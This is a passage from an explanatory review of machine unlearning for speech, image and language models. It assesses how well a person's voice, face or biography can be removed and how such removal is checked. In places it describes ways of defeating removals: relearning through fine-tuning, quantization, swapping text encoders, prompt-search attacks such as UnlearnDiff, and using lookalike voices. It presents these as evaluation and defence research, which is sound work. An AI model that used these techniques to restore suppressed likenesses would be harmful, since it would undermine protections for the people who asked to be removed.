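For the forgotten speakers, the score rose only from 0.846 to 0.871. The original model scored 0.857 on the other speakers, whose voices it cloned faithfully, so the measure barely separates a random voice from a good clone. Kim and colleagues don't report the score for two independent random voices from the original model, which would show how high fully random output can score.

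The measure is also flawed because a model that always used one average voice could score better than one that chose voices at random. An average voice is usually closer to a random voice than two random voices are to each other. A more direct test would generate many clips from one person's sample and measure how much the voices differ from each other.

### From one speaker to a hundred

Kim and colleagues got nearly the same result whether they removed one, three or ten people, with similarities between 0.159 and 0.169. Lertpetchpun and colleagues had much more trouble when they adapted the method to StyleTTS2 to remove 1, 15 or 100 people. They retrained only the component that produces the speaking style. Some of their versions copied the style of a real retained speaker, and some also pushed the output away from the forgotten voices.

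The reported AUC is the chance that a retained speaker's clone resembles its sample more than a forgotten speaker's clone does. At 0.5, the model treats the two groups alike. The table gives the best result from changing the model's weights.

| People in the forget set | Best AUC | Similarity to retained speakers | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Word error rate for forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
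| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 7.9% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5.3% |

Before the removal, both groups scored 0.87 to 0.88, while unrelated voices score about 0.63 with this recognizer. After 15 people were removed, clones of their voices still resembled them more than a stranger's voice would. With 100 people removed, the model was also noticeably worse at cloning everyone else. The studies used different models and trained different parts of them, so the decline may not hold in general. But a public service could receive far more than 100 removal requests.

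The researchers also tried filtering the samples without changing the model. If a sample's similarity to any recording of a forgotten speaker exceeded 0.86, the system replaced it with a retained speaker's sample. This achieved almost nothing, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51.

The filter seems to have failed because it replaced nearly everyone's samples. Similarity fell to about 0.63, the level of unrelated voices, for both forgotten and retained speakers. When the researchers gave the filter a perfect list of whose samples to replace, retained speakers stayed at 0.87 and the AUC was 0.90 or 0.91. The failure is therefore evidence against this threshold, and a better-chosen one might work. The researchers had used the default from the recognizer's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to a comment beside that number, the best threshold depends on the data.

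Lertpetchpun and colleagues also conclude that people in the training data are harder to suppress than people outside it. When only one speaker was forgotten, the best AUC was 0.95 for someone in the data and 0.99 for someone outside it. But each figure comes from a single person, and the person outside the data was already easier to separate before the removal (0.59 against 0.47).

With 15 people, the best AUCs were 0.77 for insiders and 0.81 for outsiders, but the method that scored 0.81 got 18% of the forgotten speakers' words wrong. The best method with clear speech scored 0.78 for outsiders, almost the same as for insiders. Two weaker methods had a gap of about 0.1, so the conclusion is plausible but not firmly established.

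### Whether the new voice belongs to someone else on the list

A model that replaces Varga's voice might answer in a voice that resembles another person who asked for removal. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measure this with the nearest-speaker score mentioned earlier, which they call Max-FSSIM:

Max-FSSIM = average over clips *u* of max { cos(*φ*(*u*), *ē_s*) : *s* in the forget set, *s* ≠ *s_u* }

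Here *φ*(*u*) is the embedding of a generated clip, *s_u* is the forgotten person whose sample the model received, and *ē_s* is the average embedding of another forgotten person *s*.

For people in the training data, Max-FSSIM was 0.91 with every method for 15 speakers and between 0.91 and 0.95 for 100 speakers. These scores exceed the recognizer's default threshold of 0.86, so the researchers interpret them as a worst-case identity leak that nobody has yet solved.

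The untouched model's equally high score is one reason to doubt that reading, and the perfect filter's score is another. The filter makes the model speak in the voices of retained speakers, who aren't on the list, yet it still scored 0.91 with 15 people and 0.94 with 100.

The threshold is also wrong for this measure. Developers normally set thresholds using pairs of single recordings, but this measure compares a clip with an average of the person's embeddings. Averaging smooths out the differences between recordings, so a clip will usually score higher against the average than against a single recording.

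The researchers could settle the question with a control. For each clip, they would draw many random groups of 14 or 99 retained speakers, average their embeddings in the same way and find the nearest speaker in each group. If the generated voices are no closer to the forget set than to these groups, the 0.91 reflects the size of the group. If they are consistently closer to the forget set, the model is leaking information about the people in it.

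### People who sound like someone on the list

Removing Varga's voice from the model could also harm other people who sound similar. For example, a woman who has lost her speech to illness may rely on a clone of her old voice, and that clone might stop working if she sounded like Varga.

Kim and colleagues tested this with recordings by other speakers that had a similarity above 0.40 to some recording of a forgotten speaker. These were unusually close matches, since recordings of different speakers average 0.09. After Teacher-Guided Unlearning, the model cloned these speakers with a similarity of 0.622, down from 0.637. The method that used a real recording as its target did much worse, at 0.411.

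This helps people who sound like the removed speaker, but it leaves a loophole. If the model still clones a woman who sounds like Varga, a fraudster can use that woman's recording to get a voice close to Varga's. Blocking that woman too would close the loophole but restrict her use of the model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between protecting one person and restricting others. Their test involved only ten forgotten speakers, chosen at random, so it probably included no siblings or skilled impressionists.

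### Suppressing a voice at the time of use

A company can also leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is speaking. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, did this with F5-TTS. They first recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for 30 retained speakers and averaged them. When a forgotten speaker's sample arrives, the system finds the direction *S* in which that person's activations *X* differ from the average, and reduces the activations in that direction:

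*X*′ = *X* − *α* (*X* · *S*) *S*

Setting *α* = 1 would remove everything in the direction *S*. Lee and colleagues used 1.2, which slightly overshoots. They applied the change only at the layers and generation steps where the speaker differed most from the average.

The method needs no training and works for people the model has never seen. It lowered similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside it. Considerable similarity remains. The Turkish cloning company described earlier accepts a customer's live reading at a similarity of 0.45. Its recognizer is of the same type as the one Lee and colleagues used, and if it scores voices like theirs, the average suppressed clone would still pass the company's check.

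Other speakers' clones didn't change, because the researchers applied the method only to people they knew were on the list. A real service would first have to recognize those people from their samples, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues' filter failed at that step. They also point out that this kind of protection depends on the company controlling access to the model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the protection.

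Lee and colleagues also tried Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two GPUs, similarity to the forgotten speakers had fallen only to 0.510, and similarity to other speakers had dropped from 0.678 to 0.549. Teacher-Guided Unlearning is a rival to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would have. Even so, the excellent result on Voicebox may not carry over to other models.

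### Requests that arrive one after another

People ask for removal at different times. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed speakers from Voicebox one at a time, deleting each person's recordings before handling the next request.

Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered similarity to the first speaker from 0.721 to 0.164. After the researchers removed a second person, similarity to the first rose to 0.612, although nobody had trained the model on that voice again. By the researchers' own standard, based on 200 pairs of real recordings, a removal fails above 0.32 and recordings of one person normally score 0.46 or more, so the first speaker's voice had returned.

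The researchers attribute this to the part of the training that preserves cloning for everyone else. It strengthens the model's general ability to follow a sample, and without the first person's recordings, the model isn't trained to make an exception for her. A company could prevent this by keeping the recordings and repeating every earlier removal with each new one, but it would then have to store the voices of the people who asked for deletion.

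Their solution, CORTIS, changes only the 30% of weights that matter most for the current speaker and least for earlier ones. It also keeps a record *U* of the directions in which earlier removals changed the weights, and subtracts from each new update *δ* the part that lies along them:

*δ* ← *δ* − *U U*ᵀ *δ*

After five requests, similarity to each of the five people was below 0.2, but similarity to other speakers had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527. The experiment used only one model and one sequence of five people with quite distinct voices.

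CORTIS only partly solves the storage problem. The company no longer needs the recordings, but it keeps the directions in *U* and a measure of which weights mattered for each person, both computed from the deleted speech. The researchers reject a competing method partly because it keeps information derived from forgotten speakers, and a regulator might raise the same concern about CORTIS.

### Attempts to bring a voice back

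The return of the first speaker's voice also matters for security, because someone who downloads a model can train it further. Kim and colleagues tried to reverse their own removal this way, using 15 minutes of speech from each of the ten forgotten people. Similarity to those people rose to 0.735, higher than in the original model, but similarity to other speakers fell to 0.303. The researchers argue that this is ordinary fine-tuning, which an attacker could do with another speech model anyway.

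An attempt to recover the forgotten voices with one minute of audio per person left similarity to those speakers at 0.162. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that a fraudster with a short clip couldn't recover the voice. But the attempt also reduced similarity to other speakers to 0.226, so it had damaged cloning in general, and a gentler attempt might have worked.

The sequential requests suggest an easier attack, in which someone continues ordinary training on other people's speech and then supplies a 3-second sample of the forgotten person. None of these studies tried it. Of the four studies on speech generators, only Kim and colleagues' 2025 study used listeners or deliberately tried to recover a voice, and none checked its similarity scores with a second recognizer.

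### Removing a speaker from speech recognition

Exact retraining is a more useful target for models that turn speech into text. Such a model can't speak in Varga's voice, so the concern is whether it reveals that she was in the training data. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognizer on 100 people, then removed five of them by training the model to move its internal representations of those five away from the clusters their recordings formed.

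To check the result, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal numbers whether a speaker was in the training data. On new recordings of the five people, its accuracy was 60.1% for the original model, 52.7% for a model retrained without them and 52.6% after the removal. Two other removal methods left the model almost unable to transcribe the five people's speech, with word error rates above 99%. One of these lowered the classifier's accuracy to 43.0%, but a score far below the retrained model's isn't better, because the model still processes these people's speech differently from strangers' speech.

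The match with retraining is encouraging, though it comes from five speakers and one kind of test. The people who stayed in the data may have lost some privacy. The classifier's accuracy for them rose from 70.4% to 74.8%, compared with 69.8% after retraining.

A speaker may instead want a meeting transcript to leave out her words, whether or not the model trained on her voice. Su, Yan and Le (2026), in *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, built an add-on that uses short voice samples to find such speakers and scramble the information about what they are saying. The share of their words that appeared in the transcript fell from 72.3% to 48.2% in English meetings. In Mandarin meetings, the share of their characters that appeared fell from 73.6% to 27.3%. Some of the remaining matches could be common words that other people also said, but 41.6%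 of the speakers' rare words still appeared in the English transcripts.

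## Removing a face from an image generator and checking the result

Unlike a speech model, an image generator retrained without any pictures of Ilse Varga probably could not imitate her from her name. Exact retraining is therefore a sensible goal for generators that work from names, but it is so expensive that researchers edit the finished model instead. Most of their methods change how the model responds to a name, and it may still be able to draw the face.

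### Cutting the link between a name and a face

In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers let the text encoder's output influence the network that draws the picture. Developers can edit the encoder, these layers or the rest of the network.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, sort most removal methods into two families. Output-based methods train the network to respond to a person's name as it used to respond to a harmless substitute, called an anchor. In simplified form, training minimizes

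‖*ε_new*(Ilse Varga) − *ε_old*(a woman)‖² + ‖*ε_new*(others) − *ε_old*(others)‖²

Here *ε_old* and *ε_new* are the noise the network predicts before and after the edit, given the same noisy picture and the prompt in brackets. The part about Varga makes her name produce an unspecified woman, and the part about others keeps their names working as before. The edit typically takes thousands of training steps.

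Attention-based methods change the cross-attention layers so that Varga's name has the same effect on the image as "a woman". They are much faster than methods that need noisy images because they use only the prompt's embeddings, but their results can be less stable.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, edit only the text encoder. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the person. A small second network learns to identify which prompts mention the person from the numbers the encoder produces, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable. Training takes a few seconds.

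Changing only the text encoder leaves the image network untouched, so anyone who has the weights can restore the original model by putting back the original encoder. Encoders are easy to swap. Farashah and colleagues took text encoders they had edited to suppress nudity and moved them from one generator to another, where the edits still had some effect without further training. The method therefore suits a model that a company hosts better than one that anyone can download.

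Removing a name can also leave other ways of asking for the same person. Pham and colleagues give the example of "the first Black U.S. president" for Barack Obama. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, measured how strongly their method detected Elon Musk in a prompt. "CEO of Tesla" gave 63% of the signal his name gave, and "Founded SpaceX" gave 55%.

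Pham and colleagues' remedy is to train on prompts that put the name in many settings, such as "Henry Cavill waving". Those prompts all contain the name, so a checker should also try other spellings, which had allowed Stable Diffusion to draw Thandiwe Newton, and descriptions that leave the name out.

### Counting recognized celebrities

To check a removal, researchers usually generate pictures from prompts that name the person and use a celebrity classifier to identify who is shown. They do the same for people the model should still be able to draw. Farashah and colleagues used the free GIPHY Celebrity Detector on 250 pictures from prompts naming the erased people and 2,500 from prompts naming 100 other celebrities.

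Before any removal, the classifier recognized the celebrities the researchers did not erase in 89.8% of their pictures. This fell to 89.7% after the researchers erased only Melania Trump, and to 82.6% after they instead erased ten actors and models. In both cases, the classifier recognized the erased people in less than 1% of their pictures.

The loss of about seven percentage points is an average over 100 people, so most of them may have become slightly harder to recognize, or a few may have become impossible to draw. The loss also grew with the number of people erased, and ten removals are very few for a public service.

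Studies often combine the two results into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of erased people's pictures that the classifier fails to recognize and the share of other people's pictures that it recognizes. With ten people erased, a method called GLoCE scored slightly higher than TEA because it did less damage to pictures of other people, even though the classifier still recognized the erased people in 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures of them (13 out of 250). Someone who has asked for removal would want to see that recognition rate reported separately.

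A method can also do well on this test by drawing no face at all, because the classifier then has no one to recognize. Farashah and colleagues therefore counted how many of the pictures generated for the erased people contained a face. They also tried to make the model draw those people again with an attack called UnlearnDiff, which uses the model's weights to search for prompts that defeat the removal.

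| Method | Part of the model it changes | Erased people's pictures that contain a face | Attack success with ten people erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Image network | 66–74% | 92% |
| UCE | Cross-attention layers | Over 98% | 76% |
| GLoCE | Adds a small module to the image network for each person | Over 98% | 38% |
| DES | Text encoder | 75% with ten people erased | 6% |
| TEA | Text encoder | At least 96.8% | 4% |

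ESD's recognition rate is hard to interpret because roughly a third of its pictures had no face. Studies should report the rate both among all pictures and among only those with a face. For example, if a classifier recognizes the erased person in 7 of 100 pictures and only 70 contain a face, the two rates are 7% and 10%.

The rates in the last column are imprecise because each comes from only 50 pictures, and the gap between DES and TEA is a single picture. The attack also works through the prompt, which is what DES and TEA defend. Their low rates are evidence that it is hard to get the face with a prompt, but the image network may still be able to draw it.

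The larger problem for most people is that the classifier can identify only celebrities. It would never identify Varga, so a company could do nothing and still pass the test. Checking whether her face had been removed would require a face recognizer and real photographs of her. It would also require pictures generated before the removal, because a low score afterwards is not evidence of removal if the model could never draw her.

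The result also depends only on the classifier's top match. A generated face that still looks a lot like the erased person counts as a success if the classifier rates it slightly closer to someone else.

The test must also use the version of the model that the public will get. Companies often distil a generator, training a faster copy that needs 2 to 8 steps per picture instead of 50 to 100. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, warn that unwanted content can carry over into the copy and even become more common there. They found that removal methods designed for the slow model worked poorly on the fast one. Editing the original and then distilling it did about as well as their own method for editing the copy directly, but took far more computing time.

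### Looking for the face without using the name

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edited models could still produce the erased content without a text prompt. The researchers took a picture of the erased person and looked for starting noise from which the edited model would reproduce the picture. They reasoned that a model that could do this must have kept some visual knowledge of the person.

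They applied this test to twelve removal methods, covering nudity, painting styles, objects and celebrities. For faces, they tested only ESD and STEREO, a newer method designed to resist attacks. The table gives the share of 50 pictures per celebrity in which the GIPHY classifier recognized the right person.

| Model and test | Taylor Swift | Elon Musk | Adam Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, best text-based attack | 98% | 100% | 92% |
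| ESD, text-free test | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| STEREO, best text-based attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEREO, text-free test | 94% | 46% | 64% |

All five text-based attacks failed completely against STEREO, so a checker who used only those attacks would have concluded that the three people had been removed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that removal methods often hide a person by cutting the link between the text and the model's visual knowledge of that person, which stays in place.

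However, the tester has to supply a picture of the person, and the likeness might come from that picture. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture, so a search could in principle find noise that encodes the whole picture, which the model would then only have to decode.

Xiang and colleagues checked for this with an untrained model, whose random weights held no information about what Taylor Swift looks like. The standard way of finding the starting noise still made the model reproduce her recognizably in 86% of cases, and the researchers' earlier version of the test did so in 88%. A reconstructed face is therefore not enough to show that a model has retained someone's likeness.

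In normal image generation, the combined size of the numbers that represent a picture should follow a predictable curve as noise replaces the picture. In the random model, it fell far below that curve, so the corrected test penalizes any search that falls too far below it. With this penalty, the random model's success rate fell to 0% for both Taylor Swift and Van Gogh's style, while the edited models still produced the results in the table.

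The correction removes a serious error, and the researchers were unusually candid in reporting a control that undermines their own earlier method. But the correction answers only part of the objection. The researchers designed the penalty after seeing how the random model failed, so that model was bound to be a fairly easy test for it. The penalty also checks only the overall size of the noise, so noise of the right size could still carry information about the picture.

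A random model is also a poor stand-in for a model that never learned a particular face. It can't draw anything, whereas an edited Stable Diffusion can draw faces in general and might be able to reproduce a stranger's face from suitable noise. The test still needs a control using a trained model that never saw the person. An easier control would be to run the test on the same edited model with pictures of people who weren't in its training data, and score the results with a face recognizer. If the model reproduced strangers' faces as often as Swift's, the test would be measuring a general ability to draw faces.

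Xiang and colleagues also looked at the edited models' internal activity and found separate clusters for four erased objects, including churches and parachutes. They take this as a sign that traces of the objects remained. But they erased each object from a separate copy of the model and measured the activity for that object in that copy, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the copies.

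The test doesn't measure imitation, even if it does detect stored knowledge, because it recovers a picture the tester already had, and a fraudster would want new ones. A more practical check would be to fine-tune the edited model on a few photographs of the erased person, and do the same for a stranger. If the model produced the erased person's likeness much sooner than the stranger's, the removal had left behind knowledge that helps the model imitate that person. Farashah and colleagues leave open how well their method would withstand such retraining.

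### Generators that work from a photograph

Removing the link between a face and a name does not help with Arc2Face, because it works from a face embedding. Exact retraining would protect Varga's face no better than it would protect her voice.

Cancino Estrada and colleagues instead trained Arc2Face to respond to one person's embedding as if it belonged to somebody else, the anchor. They repeated this for 50 people, starting from the original model each time. Their first measure is the average similarity between the generated pictures and the person's average embedding:

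similarity = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*e_j*, *μ*)

*e_j* is the embedding of generated picture *j*, *n* is the number of pictures, and *μ* is the average embedding of the person's real photographs.

A lower similarity doesn't prove that the person has gone, so the researchers added a nearest-identity test. For each picture, it finds the person whose average embedding is closest. The results go into a score called SRK:

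SRK = *A_R* / (*A_U* + 0.01)

*A_R* is the share of retained people's pictures that match the right person, and *A_U* is the same share for the erased person. The table compares the new method, PIU, with UCE and with WID, an earlier method for removing identities.

| Method | Similarity to the erased person | Similarity for retained people | SRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
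| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

UCE's results show why the second test is needed. UCE lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.59, but an SRK of 1.00 means that the erased person was still about as easy to identify as anyone else. The pictures looked less like that person, but no more like another person. In this dataset, photographs of different people who look alike typically score about 0.25, so 0.59 was still a strong likeness.

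However, SRK exaggerates small differences. If the test identifies every retained person correctly and finds the erased person in none of 25 pictures, SRK is 1/0.01 = 100. One match among the 25 lowers it to 1/(0.04 + 0.01) = 20. Reporting *A_R* and *A_U* separately would be clearer.

The nearest-identity test also needs to be read alongside the similarity score, because it would count a removal as successful even if the picture scored 0.58 for Varga and 0.59 for another woman.

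Cancino Estrada and colleagues took two precautions that make their result more convincing. Arc2Face generates faces from ArcFace embeddings, so they repeated the scoring with a second recognizer, AdaFace, and got nearly the same figures for PIU (0.31 and 92.64). They also held out about a third of each erased person's pictures from the removal process for testing. This matters because a fraudster will probably have a different photograph from the ones the company used. *IREU* (2026), a study of removal from portrait generators that take a photograph as input, also reports that its method works on new photographs of the same person.

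### Whose face appears instead

Whether the removal works can depend on the anchor, the face the model is redirected to produce in place of the erased person's. A close lookalike requires little change to the model, but a recognizer may still mistake the new face for the old one. Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, tested this on Arc2Face with 30 groups of people who were especially hard to tell apart. Redirecting the erased person to the nearest lookalike worked cleanly in only 9 groups, and the recognizer still identified the erased person in about 52% of the pictures. Redirecting to the least similar candidate worked in all 30 groups and lowered that rate to zero.

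Using an anchor too unlike the erased person may reduce image quality. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that an anchor with a similarity of 0.1 to the erased person gave the strongest removal but poorer pictures, so they settled on 0.2. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tok's study, since Tok chose among people who all looked fairly alike.

Successful redirection can harm the person whose face is used as the replacement. With the least similar candidates, 710 of Tok's 720 pictures matched the chosen replacement. PIU's anchor is the average face of another real person in the dataset, so someone who uploaded Varga's photograph could get pictures of a woman who never agreed to replace her. An invented face would be a better anchor, if the company first checked that it didn't resemble anyone real.

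### Damage to lookalikes and relatives

Erasing one person can also affect pictures of people who resemble them. When Cancino Estrada and colleagues left out the part of the training that protects others, pictures of retained people looked more like the anchor (0.395) than like the people they were meant to show (0.229). With that part included, the figures were 0.022 and 0.709. But the retained people were a general sample, so pictures of a few close lookalikes could still be damaged despite these good results.

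Work on animals suggests that erasing one subject can damage similar ones. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used ten methods to erase one dog breed at a time from Stable Diffusion. A classifier then recognized other breeds in only 42% to 79% of their pictures, down from 100%, depending on the method and the breed erased. By contrast, erasing Melania Trump with TEA lowered recognition of 100 assorted celebrities by only 0.1 percentage points on average. The methods and subjects differ, but an average over mostly unrelated people could easily hide damage to those most similar to the person erased.

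Shivam and colleagues suppressed eight public figures one at a time and checked how each change affected four similar or related people, such as Natalie Portman and Emma Stone for Scarlett Johansson. They generated each picture before and after the change, with the same prompt and starting noise, and compared the faces. The average similarity was 0.160 for the suppressed people and 0.760 for the similar or related people.

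An unaffected picture would have scored 1, so the neighbours' faces did change, but the change was fairly small. For most of the erased people, the original model's pictures from different prompts had a similarity of only about 0.45 to 0.66.

The 0.160 average needs more caution. The averages cover only pictures in which the recognizer found a face, and it found none in 20.8% of the erased people's pictures, compared with 3.4% of the neighbours'. The original model also drew some people so inconsistently that its own pictures of them scored only about 0.15 against one another. For those people, a low score after the removal is weak evidence that the removal worked.

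The neighbours were also mostly colleagues and rivals. Obama's were Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, who don't look much like him. None of these studies tested relatives, who may look like the erased person and have the same surname. If Varga had a well-known sister, a method that works on names might suppress her because of the surname, and one that works on face embeddings might do so because of the resemblance. Testing this would mean erasing one of two siblings and scoring the other separately by name and from a photograph.

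## Removing a person from a language model, and what a checker can prove

If Ilse Varga asks a company to remove her from a chatbot, she may want it to remove facts about her, the text of her columns or the chatbot's ability to write in her style. Research on removing people from language models has concentrated on facts. Some recent methods stop a model from answering questions about a person, but showing that the knowledge is gone is much harder.

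### Invented authors and real celebrities

Most of this research uses one of two benchmarks from 2024. The older one, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), contains profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors don't exist, a model fine-tuned only on the others has no information about the removed ones. Researchers can therefore produce, with little compute, a model that was not trained on the person being removed, which they can almost never do for real people.

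TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model matches that reference model. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried removed the authors effectively. A few months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for removing two authors. With 10 or 20 authors, the older methods it tested mostly produced nonsense. This isn't forgetting, because a model never trained on those authors would still answer in normal sentences.

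*RWKU* (2024) uses 200 real famous people and 13,131 test questions and prompts. The models learned about these people in their original training, so the task is closer to a real removal request. But nobody can afford to retrain a large model without every text that mentions a film star, so there is no reference model. Researchers instead check whether the model still knows the person and related people, and whether its general abilities have suffered. They often test only the first ten people on the list, either one at a time, as in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), or all together, as in *RepSelect* (2026). *RWKU* ranked people by Wikipedia page views, so the results may not apply to less famous people, such as a regional columnist.

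Both benchmarks are still in use, and results on TOFU now vary widely. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight methods for removing two authors from a model with 3 billion weights. A chatbot scored how much the answers still revealed about those authors, on a scale from 0 to 2. Six methods scored between 1.23 and 1.83, the PDU method scored 0.62, and the paper's own method scored 0.01. None of the eight methods did much harm to answers about the other authors.

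An example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows what a poor score can mean. Models that were supposed to have forgotten the fictional author Aysha Al-Hashim still gave a nearly correct answer when asked about translations of her books, listing Arabic, French and Spanish.

### Whether removal reaches an author's style

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can still write like the person. The closest study is Scharrenberg and Sun's *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026). They translated pre-1900 works by eleven Dutch authors into English and modern Dutch, and fine-tuned a small model in each language on about 500 passages. They then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to remove about 130 of those passages from the models. NPO makes unwanted text less likely and is meant to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. For some authors,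 the removal covered all their books in the collection.

A chatbot compared the models' outputs with the original passages and scored their stylistic similarity from 0 to 1. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 1.00 and 0.97, and the removal lowered them to between 0.25 and 0.35. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that removal greatly reduces stylistic similarity but does not eliminate it.

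The experiment doesn't really support either half of that conclusion. After fine-tuning, the models recited nearly every passage word for word, so the near-perfect style scores measured copying. The drop to about 0.3 after unlearning may mainly show that they had stopped reciting. The remaining similarity is also hard to interpret because the prompts differed. The original models got general descriptions of a scene, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models got the training questions, which named characters and events from the passage. The more specific prompts alone could have raised the scores.

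Nobody seems to have removed an author from a language model and then tested whether the model's new writing still resembles the author's. To test this, researchers would prompt the model for texts on subjects the author never covered and run an authorship verifier on them. They would also need texts from a model that never trained on the author's work for comparison, since some of the resemblance may come from the genre.

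A checker should run the test both with and without samples of the author's writing in the prompt, because the model may still be able to use them after removal. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) aims to keep a model able to use removed information when the prompt supplies it. In one example, a model must say how an invented author's childhood in Karachi influenced her writing, using information supplied with the question. After ordinary removal with NPO, the model said she grew up in Tokyo. After the paper's "context-aware" version, it used the supplied information correctly. This helps someone who wants a document summarized, but a model that can use a pasted biography can probably also use pasted columns to imitate Varga.

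### What comes back after removal

A model that fails to answer a question about a person may still answer it when the question is reworded. RWKU therefore includes prompts designed to get around a removal, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also tests reworded versions of TOFU's questions.

The knowledge may also be available in another language. Scharrenberg and Sun trained separate models for English and Dutch, so they couldn't test whether a removal in one language worked in the other. It may not, because when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on English text, the model also began to reproduce large parts of two French novels. A check for Varga should cover both English and the language she writes in.

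Compressing a model can also undo a removal. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose a removal changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.25. Both values round to 0.50, and the change disappears. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) cites a paper whose title calls this a "catastrophic failure" of unlearning. As with distilled image generators, a checker should test the version that people will use.

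The hardest test is further training. When BLADE's developers trained their unlearned model for one pass over the removed data, its scores got worse, and so did PDU's. *De-attribute to Forget* reports that three older methods, including NPO, quickly lost their effect under similar training, while its own method held up better but not as well as a retrained model. Further training can also bring content back without using the removed data. Fine-tuning a chatbot on another author's work brought back books that its safety training had hidden, and a removed voice returned when researchers removed a second person from the same speech model.

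Fast recovery suggests that the removal only hid the knowledge, since learning something new should take more training than regaining access to stored knowledge. But training on the removed facts also teaches them, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the model still stored them.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a control to distinguish facts that stayed in the model's weights from facts it learned during retraining. The researchers try to remove a set of facts, then retrain the model on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. They split the facts so that the retraining set reveals as little as possible about the test set. If the model recovers facts that were not in the retraining data and can't be guessed from it, they must still have been in the weights. The paper applies this to historical dates and hazardous knowledge, but it would also work for a person's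 biography.

A second control is to compare the unlearned model with a reference model retrained without the removed content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) considers further training on harmless data that doesn't contain that content. An unlearned model tends to recover the content, while the reference model ideally doesn't. The paper attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure, so even unrelated text may restore the content if its sentences resemble the removed ones.

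The two controls work best together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a checker has 100 facts about Varga, trains the model on 80 of them and asks it about the other 20.

| Model | Correct before further training | Correct after further training |
|---|---|---|
| After the removal | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Never trained on Varga | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The second model gained one answer, probably by guessing from the 80 facts. The unlearned model gained eleven, so most of its recovery came from knowledge the removal had left behind. For a real person, the second row is the difficult one to obtain, but a checker could approximate it by inventing a columnist with similar facts and giving the model the same amount of training on her.

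### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

A company that tells Varga it has removed her could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company removed her data and its influence | A record of how the company produced the current model, which an outsider can verify | Training records and data, or a cryptographic proof about them |
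| The model behaves like one trained without her data | Comparison with retrained models, or a mathematical guarantee for the removal method | The model's outputs or weights, and either reference models or the means to run the training and removal |
| The model cannot imitate her | Repeated attempts to imitate her, scored against her real work, voice or face | Outputs, and also the weights if the public can download or fine-tune the model |

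One claim can be true without the others. Retraining a speech model without Varga's recordings makes the first two claims true, but not the last. If the model is instead trained to respond to a clip of her in a random voice, only the last may be true.

### Why the weights cannot prove that data was removed

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining a model's weights cannot, in general, show whether a given record is still in there, because the same weights can arise with or without it. Even an expert with full access to the weights may therefore be unable to tell whether Varga's data was still in the model.

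Their argument depends on how training works. At each step, the model processes a batch of *b* examples and changes its weights by the average of what the examples call for:

*w_t+1* = *w_t* − *η* · (1/*b*) Σ ∇*L*(*w_t*; *x_i*)

Here *w_t* stands for the current weights, *η* for the step size, and ∇*L*(*w_t*; *x_i*) for the change computed from example *x_i*. Different sets of examples can give the same average change. If Varga's column gives a change of 2 in some weight and another text gives 4, the average is 3. Two other texts that give 1 and 5 would produce the same step in that weight. If every batch containing her column has a substitute without it that produces the same step in every weight, training without the column could have produced exactly the same model.

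The simplest case is a reprint. If another newspaper published the same column, the company could replace her copy with the reprint at every step and get identical weights. Without changing the model, it could then truthfully say that training without her copy would produce it.

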